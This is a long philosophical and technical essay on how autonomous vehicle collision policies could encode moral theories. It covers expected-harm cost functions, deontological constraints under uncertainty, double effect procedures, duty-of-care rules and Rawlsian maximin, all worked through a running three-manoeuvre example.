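# Specifying autonomous vehicle collision policies under competing moral theories

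## What a collision policy decides and why moral theories disagree about it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Such vehicles may turn out much safer than human drivers, but some collisions will be unavoidable, because a heavy vehicle at speed cannot always stop in time when a pedestrian, cyclist or car suddenly changes direction. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) adds that people switch attention too slowly for the car to hand control back to a passenger at such a moment, so somebody has to decide beforehand how the car will respond. The vehicle's *collision policy* is the rule, written by engineers or learned from data, by which it selects a manoeuvre when every available one carries a serious risk of harm.

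Manoeuvres differ in how much risk they create and who bears it. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a paper on motion planning, points out that this ability to shift risk from one road user to another has clear ethical implications, and that regulators have noticed. Moral theories disagree about how to distribute a risk that nobody can remove, so they disagree about what the policy should be.

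### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual account of the traditional design, in which separate modules run in sequence. Perception uses sensor data to identify the drivable area and the objects around the car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) splits planning further into finding a route, choosing a high-level behaviour, and working out a safe, comfortable and physically feasible trajectory that carries out the behaviour. A collision policy belongs mostly to the trajectory step.

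The steps inside it are easy to see in a planner from the Technical University of Munich, which Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe as follows:

1. The planner samples many candidate trajectories from the car's current state and estimates, for each one, the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels of validity. One test is a maximum acceptable risk, and a trajectory that exceeds it stays out of the running unless nothing better exists.
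3. It scores the trajectories in the best level available with a *cost function*, a formula that gives each trajectory a number.
4. It executes the trajectory with the lowest cost, and starts again at the next time step.

*Risk* here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, where harm is scored from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). Geisslinger and his co-authors estimate harm from the masses and speeds of the parties and the angle and area of impact. They deliberately leave out age and gender, and decline to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury.

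A moral rule can enter this procedure at several points. The harm scale defines what counts as bad. The threshold in step 2 excludes some trajectories, while the cost function in step 3 weighs one person's risk against another's, or against comfort and travel time. When no valid trajectory remains, the Munich planner drops comfort and travel time and scores risk alone. The difference between excluding an option and weighing it is roughly the difference between the two families of moral theory described below.

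Engineers wrote that cost function by hand, and anyone can read it. A *learned policy* instead uses a neural network trained to map situations to manoeuvres. People often call such systems "end-to-end", a term that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls overloaded. That survey uses it for learned systems whose representations and training objectives all centre on the final driving behaviour, even if they still contain separate modules. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), the two most prominent approaches are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. *Imitation learning* fits the policy to recordings of driving so that its output resembles what the recorded driver did. *Reinforcement learning* lets the policy act, usually in simulation, scores the results with a number called the *reward*, and adjusts the policy towards actions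 that received higher rewards.

A learned policy can only acquire a moral rule through the recordings or the reward used to train it. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the reward. In its "ethical" mode, the training cost includes the risk to all traffic participants, and a "selfish" mode serves as the comparison. The cost terms shape the network during training, but no part of the finished network has to correspond to any of them.

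Companies have moved in this direction. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The same article argues that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, depends far less on handwritten rules than its reputation suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports this, describing a learned model that both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories. But Waymo (2026) regards a pure end-to-end network as a black box, and has added an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory the main system proposes. That layer could in principle enforce a prohibition by vetoing trajectories, but because it is itself an AI system,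 the veto would be only as easy to inspect as the layer is.

### Two families of theory

In *consequentialist* moral theories, whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. Utilitarianism, the best known of these, ranks outcomes by the total welfare or harm to everyone affected. In *deontological* theories, some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. These theories typically include *constraints*, which are prohibitions that a better total alone does not justify breaking.

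Philosophers distinguish the two using a case from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he chooses will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a certain crime. The judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would save five people and kill one. Yet Foot thought most of us would tell the driver without hesitation to steer towards the one workman, but would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. A theory based only on the number of deaths would have to treat the driver and the judge alike. The problem of explaining why such cases differ became known as the *trolley problem*.

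Foot examined two explanations. The first is the doctrine of double effect, which separates harm a person *intends*, as an end or as a means, from harm a person merely *foresees*. The tram driver's plan still works if the man on the track finds a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survives, whereas the judge's plan works only if his victim dies. The second explanation separates *doing* harm from *allowing* it. Our negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than our positive duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he is weighing one negative duty against another and should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to help others.

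Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but she came to prefer the second account after noticing that whether someone kills or lets die is a separate question from whether they intend the death. Someone can let a person die because they want that person dead, and the tram driver kills a man whose death he does not want.

### One emergency, three answers

Suppose a car is carrying one passenger when two pedestrians step into the road against the light, too close for the car to stop. The software can choose among three manoeuvres.

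| Manoeuvre | Who bears the risk | Total risk | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | Two pedestrians, each with a 0.5 chance of a collision and a harm of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: brake and swerve | One cyclist riding lawfully, with a 0.5 chance of a collision and a harm of 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: brake and steer into a barrier | The passenger, with a certain harm of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

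A rule that minimises expected harm selects B, which has the lowest total at 0.4. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle and class it as utilitarian. A constraint against steering danger onto anyone selects A, because B would endanger the cyclist and C the passenger, both of whom would be safe if the car stayed in its lane. The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the worst possible harm, whatever its probability, and selects C.

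The three rules also respond differently to changes in the chance of hitting the cyclist. If it rises above 0.625, B's total passes 0.5 and the first rule switches to C. The other two rules' choices don't change as long as the chance stays above zero. Geisslinger and colleagues combine the Bayes and maximin principles in one weighted sum. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports the criticism that some of their planner's principles can directly oppose each other. The Bayes and maximin principles do so here, so the choice would depend on their weights.

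The table shows more than a dispute between consequentialism and deontology. Maximin also considers only possible outcomes, though it does not add them up, so the disagreement between B and C is arguably one among consequentialists. Foot's own reasoning points to B rather than A. A car that brakes in its lane and hits two people injures them with its own weight and speed, which puts it in the position of the tram driver, whom Foot advised to do the least injury. Double effect does not obviously forbid B, since the swerve works just as well if the cyclist gets clear. The constraint that selects A is stricter than either of Foot's distinctions, so its defenders need some further reason for it, such as the claim that nobody may redirect a threat onto a person who was not already exposed to it.

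### Do cases like this matter for real driving?

Several writers think trolley cases matter little or not at all to the programming of cars. Nyholm and Smids listed three differences between the two. In a trolley case one person makes a split-second choice on a few stipulated facts, whereas many parties plan a car's responses in advance and may consider anything relevant. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility, and they stipulate that outcomes are certain. The transport researcher Noah Goodall made the point about certainty in the same year, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised objections about realism, engineering and politics in 2018. The fullest reply is Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), which sorts the objections into four arguments and rejects each, but makes one large concession.

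Keeling calls the first the Not Going to Happen Argument. In Himmelreich's version, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall went further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019), arguing from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is always the optimal response, so the dilemma never arises.

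Keeling accepts for the sake of argument that such cases are rare, but denies that this matters. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Simplified cases likewise show which features of an act affect whether it is permissible. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the skid will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but deflecting the skid. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would be *required* to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling finds that too demanding, and concludes that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that anyone who objects that a case is unrealistic must identify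 the difference that prevents us from applying its conclusion to real cases.

Rarity alone seems a weak objection, and it gets weaker once the choice concerns risk. Davnall's claim, if true, would mean that the figures for B and C could never occur together with those for A. That would matter in emergencies where something is already inside the stopping distance, but it would not help with overtaking. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, with a solid double line on the road, an empty opposite lane and a passenger due at a meeting. The experts put safety first but were willing to bend the traffic rule in some circumstances. Although nobody in this scene is about to die, the car's margin and timing distribute risk between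 the cyclist, the passenger and anyone who appears in the other lane, and every vehicle running the same software repeats the choice. Himmelreich wanted attention to move to such everyday situations, which raise the question in the table at lower stakes and far more often.

Uncertainty is a harder matter. Nyholm and Smids describe a car with five passengers that can avoid an oncoming truck only by swerving towards an elderly pedestrian. The software cannot know the truck's weight, whether its driver will brake half a second before impact, how slippery the road is, or whether the pedestrian will jump aside. They hold that reasoning about such risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling's answer to this, the better version of what he calls the Moral Difference Argument, uses standard decision theory. Let the *w*'s be the ways the world might be, *cr* the degree of belief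 in each, and *u* the moral value of what act *a* leads to there. The act to choose is the one with the highest

EU(*a*) = cr(*w*₁) · u(*a*, *w*₁) + … + cr(*w*ₙ) · u(*a*, *w*ₙ)

Keeling says that nobody can work out expected value before settling what value is. Risk affects the credences (*cr*) in the calculation. Trolley cases show what belongs in the value assigned to each outcome (*u*), which can reflect whether a person was killed or merely allowed to die.

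This answers the charge of irrelevance, but I think part of the objection remains. Suppose the constraint against steering danger onto people is added to *u* as an extra penalty *k*, which applies whenever someone is hurt as a result of the steering. In the example, the expected value of *u* for B is then 0.5 × (0.8 + *k*), and the rule prefers A to B once *k* exceeds 0.8. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is instead 1 in 100, *k* has to exceed 79.2 to give the same answer. No finite penalty works at every probability, so a finite penalty turns the prohibition into a trade-off, while an infinite one would rule out any swerve with any chance, however small, of hurting someone. Nyholm and Smids observe that many people who reject killing the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1% chance of it to save five passengers. Trolley cases give no guidance on where the line falls between those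 two probabilities.

According to the simpler version of the Moral Difference Argument, trolley cases leave out facts that matter on real roads, such as who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer owes special protection to its passengers. Keeling accepts this but replies that a feature does not stop being relevant because others are relevant too. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reviews later work on the point. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both argue that people who create a dangerous situation may be liable to bear more of its risk, whereas the people in classic trolley cases are all equally innocent. In the example, the pedestrians crossed against the light. If the policy discounts their risk by more than half, A's total drops below 0.4 and even a rule that adds up risks selects A. The omission is therefore serious,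 but it can be fixed by adding the missing fact. Nyholm's own view had softened by then, and he now holds that comparing real crashes with trolley cases is useful at least indirectly, because spelling out the differences shows what matters in real crashes.

Himmelreich objects on political grounds that people disagree deeply about morality, so a society needs a compromise rather than one person's verdict on a dilemma. Keeling, who calls this the Wrong Question Argument, agrees that a policy needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could settle on an immoral rule. The table suggests that both have a point. Each manoeuvre endangers one party and spares the others, so choosing between the interests of the pedestrians, cyclist and passenger requires some view about what is fair. People who did not know which of the four they would be would have a reason to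 favour B, which has the lowest average risk, but a cyclist who always obeys the lights might reasonably refuse to accept it on that basis. Nyholm and Smids mention a related idea, that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify when planning in advance than when judging a driver's reaction afterwards. Who should decide the policy remains a political question, however the risks are described.

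Keeling concedes a lot to the Impossible Deliberation Argument, the objection that answers drawn from trolley cases presuppose explicit rules, while driving software increasingly learns its behaviour. He considers it decisive against algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted act, partly because they assume knowledge of the people involved that no car has. He still gives trolley cases a different role by distinguishing a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing, from a *criterion of rightness*, which explains what makes a choice right. A utilitarian can believe that only total welfare makes acts right and still advise people against calculating it for every choice. Similarly, engineers could use a moral theory to judge a car's behaviour without the car computing anything from that theory.

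The concession seems too generous for planners with a written cost function, since the Munich planner applies explicit principles to estimated risks. A modified version of the objection still applies to learned policies. Engineers can use a criterion of rightness to judge that a network should have braked in lane when it swerved, but they cannot learn from it how to train a network that will brake in lane next time, or in emergencies that its training never covered.

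## Writing the two kinds of theory as rules a vehicle can compute

Engineers who write a collision policy by hand need an exact statement of what it should do. So do engineers who train one, because otherwise they cannot tell when the training has failed. On the consequentialist side the natural candidate is to minimise expected harm. For each manoeuvre *a*, the planner adds up the risks to everyone affected:

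EH(*a*) = *w*₁ · *p*₁(*a*) · *h*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ · *p*ₙ(*a*) · *h*ₙ(*a*)

For each person, *p* is the probability of a collision, *h* is its harm, and *w* is a weight. When every weight is 1, this is the rule that selected B, the swerve towards the cyclist, in the example above.

The arithmetic is easy, and the moral choices are all in the inputs, such as the list of people whose harm is counted. Geisslinger and colleagues sum over the road users that the car has detected, so the formula omits a child hidden behind a parked van. A planner that counted only the passenger would also minimise expected harm in a sense, but it would rank A and B equally because both leave the passenger unhurt.

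The harm scale is another. The Munich planner starts from each party's change in speed, which depends on mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash reports then converts this change into a harm score, which is the probability of an injury at level 3 ("serious") or worse on a standard medical scale. A crash that would almost certainly break someone's thigh can therefore score nearly the same as one that would almost certainly kill them. Geisslinger and his co-authors wanted to avoid ranking death against lasting disability, but in practice the scale counts the two as equal, so someone who thinks death is ten times worse needs a different curve.

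Fault and consent enter through the weights. The Munich planner computes the area that each road user could reach physically and legally. If a predicted collision lies outside that area because the person would have had to break a traffic rule to get there, the planner can discount the person's risk. The discount is always below 100%, so nobody's risk is ignored entirely. The planner also slightly discounts the risk to motorised road users because their mass brings danger into traffic. As printed, the formula averages the risks over the number of road users but does not average the discount. In a scene with three road users, a pedestrian who was half responsible would therefore have a negative weight, 1/3 − 1/2, and the planner would favour putting them in more danger. The paper's stated aim is the opposite, so this is presumably a slip, but it would be a serious error in code.

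Consent works the same way. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard reports Antti Kauppinen's argument that people who use driverless cars share responsibility for the risks the cars create, so the cars should shift risk from outsiders to their users. If this lowers the passenger's weight below 0.8, C scores below 0.4 and the car steers into the barrier.

A strict consequentialist can defend such discounts only by their effects. Geisslinger and colleagues give one such defence when they argue that pedestrians who know a car will always stop may start stepping out in front of it. Their other reason is that people should answer for the risks they create. That reason concerns how the danger arose, so even this "utilitarian" formula may contain a non-utilitarian element.

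### Four ways to write a prohibition

The constraint that selected A in the example forbids steering danger onto someone who would otherwise be safe. The most literal way to encode it is to remove every manoeuvre that breaks it, then choose the remaining one with the least expected harm. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes a version for trained systems, in which one module proposes whatever earns the most reward and a second can veto it. If every available manoeuvre breaks the constraint, none remain, so the designer has to add a fallback.

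A planner can give a constraint *lexical priority* by scoring each manoeuvre with a pair of numbers, one for violations of the constraint and one for other harm, and comparing the second numbers only when the first ones tie. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why one might prefer this to an infinite penalty. A doctor has three drugs that would cure a fatal disease, and their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 1 in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity and the rule permits any of them. Using pairs of numbers correctly ranks the third drug first.

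A finite penalty is simpler to program, because it adds one more term to the cost function. If each casualty adds 1 to the total and each violation adds 100, the planner will commit a violation whenever doing so saves more than 100 people on balance. Few road emergencies involve that many people, but the penalty still falls short of a ban because, as the earlier example showed, a small enough chance of a violation adds little to the expected total.

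The fourth encoding is a threshold rule, under which the constraint holds without exception until the harm at stake reaches some level, and then no longer applies. With the level set at 100, this rule often agrees with the penalty, but they differ once the threshold has been passed. Suppose one manoeuvre breaks the constraint and saves 151 people, while another respects it and saves 150. The penalty still favours the second, but under the threshold rule the planner picks the first because the constraint no longer applies.

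| Encoding | If every manoeuvre breaks the constraint | If one violation saves 150 people on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing left to choose; needs a fallback | Forbids it |
| Lexical priority | Takes the option with the fewest violations | Forbids it |
| Penalty of 100 | Takes the lowest sum of casualties and penalties | Permits it |
| Threshold at 100 | Needs a fallback below the threshold | Permits it |

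Some philosophers deny that a threshold rule is deontological. Cook, in a thesis on the subject, quotes the objection that someone who puts constraints first in some cases and consequences first in others is a pluralist. An engineer can accept that label. Deciding where to put the threshold is harder, and the idea of a constraint doesn't help with it.

### Prohibitions when nothing is certain

A planner can usually estimate only the probability that a manoeuvre will break a constraint, and absolute prohibitions work badly with probabilities. The standard statement of the problem is in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and Tarsney sets out their main case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot him. Under your moral theory, you should kill deliberate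 attackers in defence of others, but you must never kill someone who endangers others by accident. You do not know whether the skier is acting deliberately or by accident.

A prohibition that forbids the shot on any chance of innocence would also forbid driving to the shops, while one that requires certainty would almost never apply. The obvious repair is to permit shooting when the probability of innocence is below some limit. Jackson and Smith's objection adds a second skier above a second group of ten. The probability of innocence may be within the limit for each skier, but the probability that at least one of them is innocent is higher and may exceed it. The theory then implies that you should shoot the first and should shoot the second, but should not shoot both.

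A car can likewise stay within a risk limit on each manoeuvre but exceed it over a whole journey. Suppose the limit is a 0.05 chance of injuring someone whom the constraint protects, and two manoeuvres on one journey carry independent chances of 0.04 each. Both are within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them injures somebody is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078, which is above it.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that a limit can avoid this dilemma if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Two people each face a risk of 0.04, but nobody bears the combined risk of 0.078. If neither person has a valid complaint about their own risk, then nobody has a complaint about the two together.

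This seems right for two manoeuvres, but basing constraints on individual complaints has an awkward consequence for policies. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a post summarising a paper by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk, starts from the familiar prohibition on pushing one person off a bridge to stop a train from killing two. If all three people are in suitcases, so that nobody knows who is on the bridge, pushing cuts each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and it is hard to see who could object. Engineers are in a similar position because they choose a collision policy before anyone knows who will be standing where. People's risks are not perfectly symmetrical, since some people cycle every day and never ride in a driverless car. To the extent that they are, an appeal to individual complaints supports minimising harm rather than the constraint.

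Tarsney raises another difficulty for absolutists that bears on software. Suppose someone has 1,000 buttons, each of which runs a 0.01 risk of killing a different innocent person and saves ten others. If pressing one is permissible, pressing all of them seems permissible too, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 0.99996. Now suppose a single master button does the same thing as pressing all 1,000. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least bad option is to allow the thousand separate choices and forbid the single one, but grants that this is counterintuitive. A company that installs the same software in every car is arguably pressing the master button. If so, releasing the software could be wrong even though every manoeuvre it will make is permissible.

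It is also unclear what could justify any particular limit. Tarsney derives one from *stochastic dominance*, the principle that you should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. In the simplest cases, this forbids an act once the probability that it breaks a constraint reaches 0.5. That limit would be far too lax for cars, and Tarsney presents it only as a minimum to which deontologists may add stricter principles. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers borrowing the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, finds that it faces insurmountable obstacles, and thinks it more promising to fit deontology into decision theory. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, likewise argues that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. Tarsney objects that this approach assigns finite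 values to violations and so gives up most of what made the theory deontological. The approach would give a planner a carefully chosen finite penalty for violations.

Barrington tries to keep lexical priority and still allow small risks. The planner computes the expected number of violations for each option, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and breaks ties by expected value. Without rounding, continuous quantities almost never tie, so a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of violation would outweigh any number of broken legs. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives the limit of 0.05 used above. Each manoeuvre at 0.04 rounds to 0, but the pair, with 0.08 expected violations, rounds to 0.1, so the problem of the two skiers returns. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. A car that did this might reject a manoeuvre in the evening that it would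 have made that morning. Tarsney finds it implausible that what someone may do should depend on how much of a "moral risk budget" they have already used.

Martin Smith instead discards any outcome whose probability falls below a cut-off before comparing the options. The result then depends on how finely the planner divides up the possibilities. Prediction software may represent a pedestrian's next two seconds as thousands of possible paths, each very improbable. A planner that applied the cut-off to each path separately could discard them all and drive as though the pedestrian were not there, so it would first have to merge the paths that end in a collision. Smith's own remedy is to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome is rather than how improbable, but current planners estimate probabilities, and nobody has an agreed measure of abnormality for them to use.

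### When a moving car keeps its course

The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not support treating staying in lane as an innocent default that merely allows harm, as encodings of this kind tend to do. Woollard gives the standard contrast with Bob, who must reach a hospital or die. If Bob clears the road by pushing a boulder down a slope onto someone trapped there, he does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and he declines to park his car in its way, he only allows harm, because his only connection with the death is that his car was somewhere else.

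A car that stays in its lane and hits somebody resembles the first case. Woollard imagines a driver who, distracted or frightened, fails to swerve as their car skids towards a pedestrian. We would still say that the driver did the harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. In another of her cases, a driverless car rushing a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road can either stop or drive over a trapped pedestrian. She thinks it must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm and not just failing to rescue someone.

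One complication is that no human performs the act. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses, hold that driverless cars are closer to natural disasters than to agents, and nobody has a right against a landslide. Woollard answers that we can still decide to treat a car's behaviour as its maker's or user's, much as we already do with the skidding driver, or even treat the car as an agent in its own right. On her view, this depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

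The other half of the distinction, the permission to allow harm, changes more. Human agents may sometimes allow harm because preventing it would demand too much of them. On Woollard's reading, Frances Kamm explains part of the difference between killing and letting die by what helping would impose on the person who has to help. An empty car has no body of its own to protect, so Woollard doubts that requiring it to intervene would be too demanding in Keeling's case of the motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, provided that hitting the motorcyclist is permissible. If the car has passengers, they don't sacrifice themselves when it intervenes, because the car is what puts them at risk. The permission that let a human agent refuse a sacrifice then becomes a protection for passengers against being put at risk by the car.

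A planner could approximate the distinction between doing and allowing harm by deleting the car from the scene and simulating what happens. If the victim is still hurt, the car would only be allowing the harm. The skidding motorcycle still hits the crowd without the car, and the sick passenger still dies, so those harms are allowed. In the running example, nobody is hurt without the car, so A, B and C all count as doing harm and the planner cannot use the distinction to choose between them.

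### Double effect as a procedure

The doctrine of double effect depends on intentions, which makes it look harder to program, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, did so for simple cases. Their system permits an action if it meets these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount, γ.
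3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

A fifth condition, that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all, was too hard to formalise and was left for later work.

To test the fourth condition, the program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether it can still derive the good effect. The system was tested on two trolley cases in which two people are in danger. When a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, the two survive whether or not a third person is standing there, so that person's death is a side effect and the program permits the action. When someone has to push the third person into the trolley's path, the trolley doesn't stop once that person is deleted, so the program forbids the push.

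As expected, B passes the deletion test in the running example. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the threshold γ, which the doctrine of double effect does not specify. If expected harms stand in for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utilities, B prevents 0.8 and causes 0.4, for a net benefit of 0.4. B therefore fails the condition with γ at 0.5, the value they used, and passes with γ at 0.3.

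This program is not ready for use in a car, for three reasons. It cannot handle uncertainty. It was also slow, taking 1.1 seconds to simulate the switch case from 39 logical statements, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres. More fundamentally, it requires information about the system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that exposes only its inputs and outputs, including a neural network whose goals nobody can read. The deletion test requires much less, because any planner with a simulator can remove a person from the scene and check whether the plan still works.

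### Kant and the rules of the road

Keeping course has come to be known as the Kantian policy, and it has that label in a 2026 training experiment described in a later section. Kant's strictness may explain the label, since he appeared to hold that one may not lie even to protect someone from harm, but his own formulas point to a different policy.

The formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims, roughly their principles of action, that they could will everyone to follow. "Stay in lane whatever is ahead" does poorly on this test, since anyone who might one day be trapped on a narrow road has reason not to will it. The formula of humanity forbids treating people merely as means. It would rule out steering into a cyclist so that the impact slows the car, but it does not obviously rule out B, where the plan does not depend on the cyclist being there. A Kantian could still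 object to B because the cyclist never agreed to the risk, but the pedestrians never agreed to be run over either.

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) argues that builders of machines should use Kant's theory of justice instead of his theory of virtue. Under the theory of justice, an action is rightful if it can "coexist with the freedom of every other under a universal law". For roads, this suggests public rules that bind everyone equally and let people move about without obstructing each other, which is roughly what traffic law is meant to provide.

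Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, developed a similar proposal from the law with colleagues at Ford, and he explains it in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Drivers owe other road users a *duty of care*, and traffic codes, court decisions and jury instructions set out what it requires. An automated car should obey traffic law unless it must break it to avoid a collision. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to miss a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way. If someone else breaches their duty by running a red light, the car still owes them care and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but "without dragging anybody else into it".

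In the running example, this selects A. It also supplies the reason the constraint lacked, because the pedestrians created the conflict and the cyclist and the passenger are not part of it. The encoded rule removes manoeuvres that breach a duty to third parties, then uses the remaining manoeuvres to try as hard as possible to avoid the collision. Gerdes says that much of the duty of care reduces to rules such as keeping a safe following distance and a prudent speed, and that Ford is using the work to write engineering requirements.

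The proposal's great advantage is that people can know in advance what to expect from the car. Its weak point is conflicts that nobody created, such as those caused by the mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes that Gerdes himself mentions. If a tree falls and the car can only choose which of two law-abiding cyclists to hit, no one is at fault and the car needs a further rule, perhaps minimising harm. Fault can also be misleading. Geisslinger and colleagues, citing Kauppinen, contrast a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road with one who is running for their life, and no car can tell them apart.

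Gerdes also argues that a car could never calculate the harms well enough to trade them off. This counts against precise comparisons of injury, but his rule needs estimates too, because the car must judge whether the neighbouring lane is clear and can never be completely sure. If any risk to a third party counts as involving them, the car can never swerve, so to allow swerving his rule needs a limit on acceptable risk like the ones above.

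### A rule from behind the veil

Contractualism belongs to neither family, because it judges a rule by whether everyone could reasonably accept it. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) turns John Rawls's version into an algorithm. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose worst-off person has the best chance. In a tie, it compares the next worst-off. This rule uses probabilities, unlike the maximin term in the Munich planner.

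Leben's algorithm is appealing because it does not let many small benefits add up to justify abandoning one person. Keeling rejected it in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). In an extreme case, one manoeuvre might leave one person with a 1% chance of survival and nine others unharmed, while another leaves all ten with a 2% chance. The algorithm selects the second because 2% is better than 1%, even though this raises the expected number of deaths from 0.99 to 9.8. Ten people who did not know their positions would surely choose the first, which gives each of them about a 90% chance of living. Rawls recommended maximin for the basic structure of society partly because the people choosing had no reliable probabilities. That reason does not apply to a car that computes survival chances. A contractualist could keep Rawls's original position and drop maximin,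 but for strangers with equal chances of occupying each position, the resulting rule would be much like minimising expected harm.

### Can every rule become something to maximise?

Planners minimise costs and reinforcement learning maximises rewards, so it would be convenient if every moral theory could be written as an objective. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore defend a similar idea called *consequentialising*, which means taking the verdicts of a non-consequentialist theory and constructing a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts when everyone maximises it. This requires describing outcomes in enough detail to include who does what. If "I kill one person" ranks below "five other people each kill someone", an agent who always seeks the best outcome by that ranking will not kill one person to prevent five killings.

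In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown replies that not every moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism if the word is to mean anything. On Brown's account, a consequentialist theory must give every agent the same ranking of outcomes, always leave the agent at least one permissible option, and respect dominance, a consistency requirement on choices between options. Each condition rules out some moral theories. A ranking that puts my killings lower for me and yours lower for you breaks the first. This matters less for an engineer than for a philosopher, because a fleet running a single objective could use "our cars kill someone" as the outcome to avoid.

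Risk causes more practical trouble. Barrington describes Ronnie, who points a revolver at someone. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is about to fire, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling only frightens her. A 1% risk of killing is within Ronnie's limit, so he should pull. Yet if he knew the chamber was loaded, he should not pull, because he would be certain to kill her. If he knew it was empty, he should not pull either, because there would be no point. An expected value is a weighted sum over these two possibilities, so if not pulling is better in both, it must be better overall. No assignment of values to the four outcomes can therefore reproduce Ronnie's choices. A consequentialiser can reply that killing someone after taking a 1% risk is a different outcome from killing them knowingly. That answers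 the objection, but the values then have to be worked out from the moral rule, so the objective no longer helps decide what to do.

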